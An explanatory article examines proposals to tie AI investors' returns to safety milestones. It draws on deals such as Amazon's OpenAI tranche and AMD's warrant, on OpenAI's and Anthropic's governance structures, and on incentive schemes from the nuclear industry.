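# Tying investor returns in AI companies to safety milestones

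## How investors in AI companies are paid today

Tying investor returns to safety milestones is a proposal for financing companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An investor and a company would agree that part of the investor's return depends on a safety condition, such as an outside body examining a new model before its public release. The proposal responds to the fact that investors usually earn more when a company releases a stronger model sooner. It mainly concerns frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

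As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have disclosed a large AI financing in which investors' returns depend on a safety audit. Contracts with other kinds of milestones are common in the industry, and some involve tens of billions of dollars.

A safety milestone is a condition in a contract, such as a passed audit or a completed release stage, on which a payment or right depends. An audit here means an outside body's assessment of a model or a company's safety practices against a stated standard, so a company's tests of its own model don't count. In a staged release, a company gives a model to successively larger groups of users and checks it before each expansion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two variants of one model on November 9, 2026, and kept one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2,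 for vetted organizations. This restricted access would become a staged release if Anthropic widened the group after a further check.

### Where the return comes from

The simplest way for investors to make money is to sell their shares for more than they paid. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to around $965 billion in May. About $65 billion of the increase was new money raised in May, but even without it, a stake bought in February had more than doubled in value.

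Large investors in AI companies often hold preferred stock, which carries contractual rights that ordinary shares lack. These typically include the right to get the original investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company closes or is sold, and the right to convert the preferred stock into ordinary shares. Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic carries no vote. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* describes this as the established form for cloud providers' stakes in AI developers, because it gives them the economic benefit without control. Since such an investor can't vote to delay a launch, any formal influence it has over release dates must come from a contract.

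A convertible note is a loan that the investor can swap for shares. The investor swaps if the company thrives, and otherwise remains a creditor with a claim ahead of the shareholders. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's figures for the notes it held in Anthropic at the end of March 2026. Amazon valued them at $42.2 billion, of which $36.3 billion was unrealized gain, so the notes had cost roughly $6 billion and grown about sevenfold. Amazon also held $32.0 billion of Anthropic's nonvoting preferred stock, some of it converted from notes.

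Amazon can report a profit on its Anthropic stake without selling any of it. When another investor pays a higher price for Anthropic's shares, Amazon raises the recorded value of its own. In the second quarter of 2026 it recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from revaluing that stake, compared with $27.5 billion of operating income, according to *amazon fy2026 q2 earnings analysis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that accounting rules make Anthropic record a loss when its notes become more valuable to their holders. That non-cash charge was about $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Investors record their gains as soon as the valuation rises, which may be long before anyone knows whether the latest model was safe to release.

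Ordinary lenders earn less than shareholders. A bank or bondholder receives interest and then its principal, and gets no more than that if a model succeeds, so its concern is bankruptcy. An early release that doubles the potential profit but adds some risk of bankruptcy is attractive to a shareholder and rather unattractive to a lender, unless the company needs the revenue to pay its interest.

Investors can also gain from doing business with an AI company, and for some this may matter as much as their shares. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude to their customers and compete with it. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Alongside its public share sale in November 2026, it planned a $26 billion placement with business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and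 Microsoft. A safety condition that reduced what these partners earned on their shares would not affect their sales to Anthropic.

### The losses that investors don't bear

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does. The rule is useful because few people would buy shares in a large company if they could lose their houses in a lawsuit. But it also distorts decisions about rare and very large accidents.

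A hypothetical company worth $100 billion can release a model now or test it for six more months. Releasing now has a 99% chance of adding $10 billion to the company's value and a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. Waiting removes the risk but forfeits the gain. Releasing now is a bad bet for society, because the expected harm is $20 billion and the expected gain is $9.9 billion. Shareholders still come out $8.9 billion ahead on average. Even if a court makes the company pay until nothing is left, they lose only the $100 billion it was worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion. Other people would bear the remaining $1.9 trillion of damage.

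The imbalance may be larger than this in practice, because victims would have to prove in court that the company caused their losses. It may also be smaller for an investor with holdings across the whole economy, whose other assets would lose value in a $2 trillion accident. Damage too large for any company to pay for is still a plausible assumption in this industry. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

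A safety milestone can't make shareholders pay the missing $1.9 trillion, but it can make the later, tested release worth more to them than the early one when they compare the two beforehand.

### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

On February 27, 2026, Amazon and OpenAI signed the most prominent milestone contract in AI so far. Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's preferred stock on March 31 and committed to a further $35 billion. Investors call such an instalment a tranche and normally pay it only when its conditions are met.

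According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon could buy any or all of the remaining $35 billion of OpenAI shares at any time, "in its sole discretion". It had to buy the rest once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. If neither had happened by December 31, 2028, the obligation would generally end.

GeekWire went through the contract itself. Reaching the milestone would be a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon had five business days to pay. For a public listing, Amazon got four weeks from OpenAI's notice or five business days from the public prospectus, whichever was later. Either company could ask a court to force the other to perform, and the contract capped damages at the amount not yet invested. The equity commitment would also lapse if a separate collaboration agreement between the two companies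 ended, and they have not published that agreement. On the same day OpenAI expanded its cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years and agreed to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity built on Amazon's Trainium chips. (The industry measures large computing purchases by the electricity they draw. A big nuclear plant produces about 1 gigawatt.)

The companies redacted the milestone's definition from the public copy. Shortly before they signed, The Information reported, citing three people involved, that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities. Other outlets repeated this widely. When the deal was announced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took that as a sign that the milestone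 was something else. Read literally, though, Altman's statement rules out only a deal that ends at AGI, while the report described a payment that AGI would trigger. Neither company has confirmed the report that AGI could trigger the payment.

Amazon then paid the whole sum within about five months. It disclosed in a July 31 filing that it had invested $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not specify why it had paid. The fullest explanation comes from the Financial Times, as relayed in Chinese by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. The Financial Times reported that neither trigger had occurred, and that Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April,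 which allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI with cloud services. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon deal. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the dates and the terms.

For anyone copying this structure, the wording about Amazon's discretion matters more than the redacted milestone. The milestone set when Amazon had to pay, but Amazon was free to pay earlier and did so when its commercial reasons were good enough. Even if the redacted words had been "OpenAI passes an independent safety audit", Amazon could still have paid the $35 billion in July without one. A condition meant to hold money back has to bar the company from taking it until somebody certifies that the milestone has been met.

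A tranche also affects the company more than the investor, because it determines when OpenAI gets cash. Amazon's return still depends on what its OpenAI shares are eventually worth and on how much computing OpenAI buys, and neither has any disclosed link to safety.

### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave its customer OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. A warrant may take effect only after a stated event. This one covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025). At $600 a share, the highest price target in the contract, the shares would be worth $96 billion.

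The shares vest in tranches, meaning that OpenAI earns them in stages. The first tranche vests after AMD delivers 1 gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and all 160 million shares can vest only once OpenAI, or others buying on its behalf, have purchased 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets that rise to $600 for the final tranche. Even then, OpenAI can't use the vested part of the warrant until it meets further technical and commercial conditions. Shares that are still unvested or unusable lapse on October 5, 2030, or sooner if AMD ends the supply agreement for cause.

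On the first page of the warrant, the parties describe it as an incentive for OpenAI "to make substantial purchases" of AMD's products. AMD (2025) announced that the first gigawatt would start going into service in the second half of 2026. The warrant is therefore a very large payment for buying more chips, and it also depends on AMD's share price. The companies redacted the detailed vesting schedule and the list of exercise conditions, so an outsider can't rule out a safety term among the technical ones. Neither company mentioned one in the announcement.

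The warrant's design is still useful because it separates earning shares from being able to use them. OpenAI earns its shares through purchases and then has to meet a second set of conditions. A safety audit could be added to that second set without changing the commercial bargain in the first. But AMD and OpenAI can amend or waive any of the warrant's terms by written agreement, without anyone else's consent, and a safety version would need to prevent that.

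### Why delay is expensive

Release dates matter so much to investors partly because AI companies commit to enormous spending before they know what they will earn. Anthropic's filings show that by November 10, 2026 it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 30, 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in agreements without fixed dollar amounts.

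Anthropic owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $121.3 billion in such commitments to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, though Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. In September, Reuters put the share of an earlier $518 billion estimate that was non-cancellable or owed regardless of use at about 80%, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That estimate and the $900.9 billion total are defined differently, so the 80% can't be applied directly to the larger figure.

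Anthropic's income is much less secure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) points out that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it must therefore "grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter. At the third-quarter pace, a full year would bring in roughly $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion falling due, and Anthropic also has salaries and other bills to pay. The obligations also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest computing deals alone will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

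Anthropic owes the $70.7 billion, nearly $6 billion a month, whether it releases its next model in March or in June. A delay would also cost it the revenue the new model would have brought in. A company with flexible costs could cut spending to make up part of the shortfall, but Anthropic mostly can't. If a three-month delay held back a tenth of revenue at the third-quarter pace, the company would be about $1.7 billion short and would have to find the money from reserves or new investors. Investors who also sell it computing power would have two reasons to dislike the delay, because both their shares and their customer would look weaker.

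Some evidence suggests that AI companies can survive short delays. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its two most advanced models for several weeks, yet it made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion, and revenue rose from $11.6 billion to about $17 billion the next quarter. This is only one case, in a year when customers wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply, so it is weak evidence about a delay of many months while a rival releases something better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said that the company plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, which should leave some slack. In September he publicly called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He may well mean it, but Anthropic still owes its suppliers nearly $6 billion a month.

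### What a drafter has to settle

A payment tied to a safety milestone has to outweigh what the investor and the company gain by releasing early. For an investor like Amazon, that gain includes sales of computing. A modest bonus would probably not change anyone's plans, because it would be small compared with a $35 billion tranche or a warrant that could be worth $96 billion.

The drafter then has to define the milestone. AMD and OpenAI chose gigawatts of chips, which they could count. "Safe" is closer to "AGI", a term whose meaning two honest parties can disagree on with billions of dollars at stake. The drafter also has to choose a certifier, since neither the company nor an investor who profits from the release can credibly judge whether the milestone has been met. OpenAI and Microsoft faced this problem over AGI and agreed in 2025 to have a panel of experts judge whether it had been reached.

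It makes sense to choose the instrument only after that. Shares, warrants, tranches, bonds and executive pay reward different people at different times. OpenAI's early investors accepted another device, a profit cap, which limits what an investor can earn. The last step is to keep the parties from bypassing or changing the terms they signed. Amazon was free to pay before any milestone was met, and AMD and OpenAI can rewrite their warrant at any time if both agree. In a safety-linked deal, both parties may want to change the terms if a profitable model is ready before the audit is finished.

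## Limits on investor returns at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 it had concluded that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors. According to the legal scholar Gad Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), investors and employees shared in the subsidiary's profits up to a cap. Profits above the cap went to the nonprofit, which also controlled the subsidiary.

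OpenAI's first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Later investors reportedly had lower limits. According to one rumor in the press, Microsoft's limit was 20 times the $1 billion it invested in 2019.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the cap. It wanted most of the money to benefit everyone if AGI turned out to be enormously profitable. It also wanted to weaken the profit motive for the people who owned and built the technology, so that they would balance commerce with safety "rather than focusing on pure profit-maximization". In Weiss's reconstruction of the second reason, most investors will give up some money to protect society, but large enough returns will tempt them to ignore the danger, so a cap removes the largest returns.

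The cap was much better suited to sharing wealth than to changing behavior. If an investor's $10 million had grown to $400 million and a rushed release would add another $50 million, the investor would keep all of it, just as an uncapped investor would. The incentive to rush would weaken only near the $1 billion ceiling. The cap also applied equally to all profits, whether they came from a carefully tested model or an untested one.

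### The 2025 recapitalization

Investors eventually pushed OpenAI to drop the cap. Reuters reported that a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 was contingent on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap within two years. That December, OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* said that investors wanted to back the company but, at the scale of capital it needed, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would keep shares and run charitable programs but lose control of the business.

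The plan could proceed only if two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, did not oppose it. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. In April 2025 more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged both officials to intervene, as Goldman (2025) reported. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only a possible means to that end. The signatories concluded that moving control from a charity to a business did not advance the charity's purpose.

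OpenAI replied, in effect, that a nonprofit without capital couldn't advance the mission either. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the company said nonprofit oversight had deterred investors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), later wrote that the nonprofit's stake would gain value as the company succeeded and would fund philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment.

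OpenAI was probably right about the investors, given the terms of the 2024 round. But the same terms also count against the common criticism that the cap was too high to matter. As Weiss observes, investors would have had little reason to press for the cap's removal if they had never expected their returns to reach it.

OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave its nonprofit in control, and completed the recapitalization on October 28. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes all these holdings as "the same type of traditional stock". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* concluded that the profit caps were gone. The letter's organizers were a little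 more cautious and complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its current caps. Transformer is probably right, since a cap is hard to reconcile with stock that rises in proportion to the company's value.

Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Before the change, it reportedly owned about 2% of the business, plus all profits above the caps. It now owns 26%. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had let everyone else take out $1 trillion in total. If the business were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have had about $10 billion under the old terms and would have $130 billion under the new ones. If the business were worth $5 trillion, those figures would be about $4 trillion and $1.3 trillion. The nonprofit is therefore better off in ordinary scenarios but worse off if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the scenario OpenAI designed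 the cap for.

To make up some of that loss, the foundation also received a warrant that gives it additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price, the more shares it receives. OpenAI hasn't said how many shares that could be. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 valuation would make the company worth about $5 trillion, if OpenAI's total number of shares stayed the same.

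This warrant is a milestone contract with a commercial milestone, like the one AMD gave OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that it gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public might be better off with caution. The objection is serious because a committee of the nonprofit decides whether OpenAI may release a model. The 15-year horizon probably weakens this incentive, since no single launch will decide the share price in 2040 and a disaster could make the warrant worthless. Still, when OpenAI and the two states agreed on a milestone payment for the body responsible for safety, they tied it to the share price.

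### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general obtained safety commitments in return for not objecting to OpenAI's recapitalization. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. On other questions they can balance the two, as directors of a public benefit corporation normally do.

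The nonprofit also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or stop its release. It can do so even when the model falls within the risk thresholds for release. The agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) goes into more detail:

- The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
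- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but may attend all of the company's board meetings and sees what its directors see.
- The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change.
- The agreement ends only if both the state and OpenAI consent in writing.

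The letter's organizers counted 20 concessions and judged the result much better than OpenAI's first proposal but weaker than the structure it replaced. They doubted that the committee would be independent in practice. At the start, only the committee's chair sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and OpenAI had a year to add a second such director. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's exact powers. The organizers also thought it unrealistic for part-time directors to oversee a company of thousands without their own staff.

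The commitments could also change. A critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify them if its structure got in the way of a public share sale.

For an investor, the committee adds a risk of delay. The shares will probably lose value if it halts a model and gain value if it approves one, so shareholders have a financial interest in approval, whatever the tests find. They would have a reason to want thorough tests only if a release that passed them paid more than one that skipped them, and neither state's terms provide for that.

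OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would judge whether AGI had arrived. Transformer reported that Microsoft would keep receiving roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed that it had. This is a useful precedent because two large companies agreed to let outside experts end a very valuable stream of income. But the panel was to judge how capable the technology was, and a model could pass that test and still be dangerous.

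### Why a cap can turn an investor against safety spending

Weiss argues that even a well-enforced cap may fail to change what investors want. His first reason is that many of them can profit in other ways. Corporate investors took part in deals that supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. When Microsoft exchanged its old stake in OpenAI for ordinary shares, for example, OpenAI also promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. A cap on Microsoft's shares would not have applied to that money.

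Weiss also argues that a cap may lead investors who do care about the value of their shares to reject gambles that uncapped investors would accept, and safety spending can be such a gamble. This is because capped investors get none of the gains above the ceiling but still bear losses below it.

His example is Alpha, a startup worth $100 million. Romeo and Juliette each own half, and both must agree to any decision about safety. Romeo's payout is capped, with any excess going to a nonprofit, while Juliette's is uncapped. The managers propose a safety feature that would benefit society. It has a 50% chance of raising Alpha's value to $120 million, for example by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because the feature costs more than it saves.

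On average, Alpha would be worth $105 million, a gain of $5 million. Juliette's half would be worth $60 million or $45 million, an average of $52.5 million. She starts with $50 million, so she expects to gain $2.5 million and votes yes. Romeo's vote depends on his cap.

| Romeo's cap | Payout without the feature | Payout if Alpha falls to $90 million | Payout if Alpha rises to $120 million | Average with the feature | Expected change |
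|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $45 million | $60 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |

With a $500 million cap, Romeo is far below the limit and votes like Juliette. With a $5 million cap, he gets $5 million whatever happens, so even a slight concern for society would make him vote yes. With a $50 million cap, he is already at the limit, so he gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails. Unless he cares enough about society to accept an expected loss of $2.5 million, he vetoes a feature that is good for the company and the public.

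A cap fixed in dollars will also have different effects over time. As Alpha grew, a $500 million cap would at first be irrelevant, then become obstructive, and finally make investors indifferent.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the safety measure making Alpha's value less certain. Many safety measures work more like insurance. Suppose instead that Alpha has an even chance of being worth $120 million or $80 million, and that a safety feature would make it worth $99 million for certain. Juliette's average payout would fall from $50 million to $49.5 million, so she would vote no. Romeo, whose payout is capped at $50 million, would receive either $50 million or $40 million without the feature, an average of $45 million. With it he would receive $49.5 million, so the capped investor would vote for safety.

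A cap near the current value of the shares could reverse the choice in the earlier example of a $100 billion company deciding whether to release a model early. Its shareholders favored the early release because the likely $10 billion gain outweighed their small expected loss. If they had already reached their caps, the gain would go to somebody else and they would still bear the expected loss, so they would rather wait. This is more or less what OpenAI hoped for in 2019. But these shareholders would also have no financial reason to prefer releasing the model after six months of successful testing over never releasing it, because that gain would go to somebody else too.

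Weiss also gives Romeo a veto, which OpenAI's capped investors didn't formally have. The nonprofit's board was in charge, and the nonprofit stood to receive any returns above the cap. In the $50 million case, Alpha's nonprofit would receive $10 million if the feature succeeded and nothing otherwise, an expected gain of $5 million. A board acting in the nonprofit's interests would therefore approve the feature over Romeo's objection. Weiss answers that investors who supply the money and computing have influence regardless of their formal rights. The 2024 funding round supports him. OpenAI's investors had no formal power to abolish the cap, but it was apparently gone within about a year of that round.

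### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic instead changed who chooses its directors. It is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although Anthropic picked the first group. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors.

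*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or as the company reached certain fundraising milestones. So Anthropic already had a contract in which a right depended on a milestone, although the right was a vote rather than a payment and the company triggered it by raising money.

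Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share sale sets out a more elaborate arrangement with five classes of stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe the classes in some detail.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
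| N | Strategic business partners | Generally none | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share, and each co-founder has one vote on how to use it. It keeps its 50.1% however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that this arrangement will last until about three years after the number of co-founders at the company falls below three. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and the co-founders use their share to decide who fills the other three seats.

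The trust therefore looks stronger than the founders on paper, but its power has limits. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders can still overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Weiss worries that in any such arrangement, outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest than founders but still make worse decisions because they know less about the technology.

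According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the business, even in the long run, and lower the value of their shares. It said it might delay or abandon opportunities in pursuit of its public purpose, and gave the example of image and video generators, which it had chosen not to build so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. It also told them not to expect dividends in the foreseeable future and said it could not assure them that it would achieve its purpose.

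Shareholders learn from these warnings that safety may cost money. If the directors hold a model back for six months, Class A shareholders share the cost, and they get no special payment if the delay prevents an accident. Anthropic has asked them to accept decisions they can't control without giving them a reason to want those decisions.

The people who do have control also have financial motives. The Class F share has no financial rights, but each co-founder also holds more than 240 million Class A shares, counting certain stock options, and their value rises and falls with that of everyone else's shares. The co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity to charity. The pledge should reduce their private gain from a rushed release, although a founder who cares a great deal about a charity may want the donation to be as large as possible.

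### Promises to give away very large profits

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would extend this sort of pledge to a whole company. An AI company would promise to donate part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output, which is now over $1 trillion a year. It resembles OpenAI's cap, but the threshold applies to the company's annual profits rather than to each investor's return.

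A company gives up little by making a promise of this kind early, when profits above the threshold seem remote, but the promise could matter a great deal if they arrive. It mainly concerns who should benefit from AI. Below the threshold, it has no effect on whether a company releases a model early. Above it, shareholders keep a smaller share of each additional dollar, whether the profit comes from a well-tested model or a reckless one.

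None of the following arrangements makes an investor's return depend on a safety result. Suppose OpenAI or Anthropic released two equally profitable models, one that had passed an independent audit and one that had not been audited. Investors would have earned the same amount from both under OpenAI's old cap, and the same is true of the ordinary shares that replaced it. The company would donate the same amount for each under a Windfall Clause. A safety committee or a board chosen by trustees might stop the unaudited model, but shareholders would earn nothing extra from the audited one.

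## What nuclear power, electricity and oil drilling show

Companies that run reactors, power lines and oil wells can also profit from risks that fall mostly on other people. Their regulators and insurers have spent decades tying money to safety, or to measures they hoped would track it. None has tested the exact arrangement proposed for AI investors, but they have far more experience with such incentives than AI companies do.

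### Paying reactors to run

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all of America's commercial nuclear reactors. State commissions set the utilities' prices and mostly let them recover their costs, so a utility gained little by running a reactor well. Some states tried to fix this with incentive programs, which often set targets for a plant's capacity factor, the electricity it generates divided by what it would generate at full power all year. A utility could earn a reward for beating its target, but might have to bear the cost of replacement electricity itself if it fell short.

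A high capacity factor can be a sign of safety, because a well-maintained reactor breaks down less often. But an operator can also raise it by putting off repairs. In *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), the federal safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warned that a utility might hurry work, take shortcuts or delay a shutdown to hit its target. The NRC was especially worried about sharp thresholds, where a utility that narrowly misses the target must pay for most or all of the replacement power.

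Suppose a plant has an annual output target of 75% of capacity and is on course for 75.2% when, in December, an engineer finds a valve that needs a three-day repair. Three days are 0.8% of a year, so shutting down would leave the plant at 74.4%. If missing the target costs the utility $20 million, it may well put off the repair until January. If it instead loses $2 million for each percentage point of lost output, the shutdown costs about $1.6 million, and the utility has much less reason to keep running with the faulty valve.

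The NRC suggested a fairly broad band of acceptable performance within which no money would change hands. It also suggested averaging performance over three or four years, so that a short shutdown would have little effect. New York's commission already used such a band, with a sliding scale outside it. In California, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) accepted the risk of equipment failures and long outages at its Diablo Canyon plant for 28 years, which gave it a reason to maintain the equipment.

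The NRC could not point to an accident. It thought the programs had little influence on safety at the time, and most of the state commissions that commented on its draft said sensible programs did no harm. Its warning was therefore a convincing argument about incentives rather than an empirical finding. An AI contract that paid $1 billion if a model passed its audit by December 31, and nothing if it passed a day later, would put the same pressure on the company and probably on the auditor too. Sustainability-linked bonds, whose interest rate depends on environmental targets, often have the same kind of cutoff. The simplest remedy is to leave out the deadline. If investors insist on one, the payment can shrink slightly with each week of delay.

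Gradual payment is unsuitable for some safety tests. A test of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon needs a fixed pass mark, and a model that gets 90% of the way to passing should not earn 90% of a bonus. The payment can vary with the number of release stages a model has completed, while the standard for each stage stays fixed.

The NRC also objected to payments based on its own inspection ratings. It used the ratings to identify trends and decide which parts of a plant needed a closer look, and it considered the numerical scores of limited significance. If a utility's income depended on the scores, its managers might try to raise them and neglect the underlying problem. This is a problem for tying returns to an AI audit, because engineers will be less frank with an auditor whose report decides a billion-dollar payment.

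### Grades and insurance premiums

Nuclear utilities also grade one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that about 20 inspectors visited each site every two years, spending two weeks preparing and two weeks on site. A third of them were borrowed from other utilities just for that inspection. INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5.

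INPO's president revealed the grades once a year at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it there, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. About 40% of sites got a 1, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO could also bypass executives. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites a case in which INPO shared unheeded warnings with a utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

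Insurance adds a financial penalty to this peer pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, requires its members to join INPO. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers harm to the public, inspects plants itself and gives each site an engineering rating that can add a surcharge to the site's premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that this rating correlates with INPO's safety index and with NRC reports, so a plant that INPO rates poorly tends to pay more for liability insurance.

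The premium adjustments seem to have been modest. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that a plant's safety performance could cut its liability premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. On a hypothetical premium of $1 million, the worst plant would pay $500,000 more than the best. A 1-gigawatt reactor selling electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour takes in about $720,000 a day, so its owner would lose far more by shutting down for a week than it could save on the premium. If insurers made plants safer, they probably did it mainly through inspections and advice.

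Insurers appear to have judged the danger fairly well. Trout cites a 1981 analysis which inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, meaning one reactor running for 400 years or 400 reactors for one. A government-commissioned report at the time put it at once in 20,000. Later accident data fit the insurers' estimate better. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the comparison, but the figures come from other people's earlier studies.

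Reactor owners also have an unusually strong reason to police one another. If an accident exhausts the ordinary insurance, the owners of all covered reactors must contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the resulting total at about $16.3 billion per incident, which is the limit of the industry's liability. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) adds that one accident could lead governments to close every plant, and contrasts this with finance, where the public cannot easily do without the banks.

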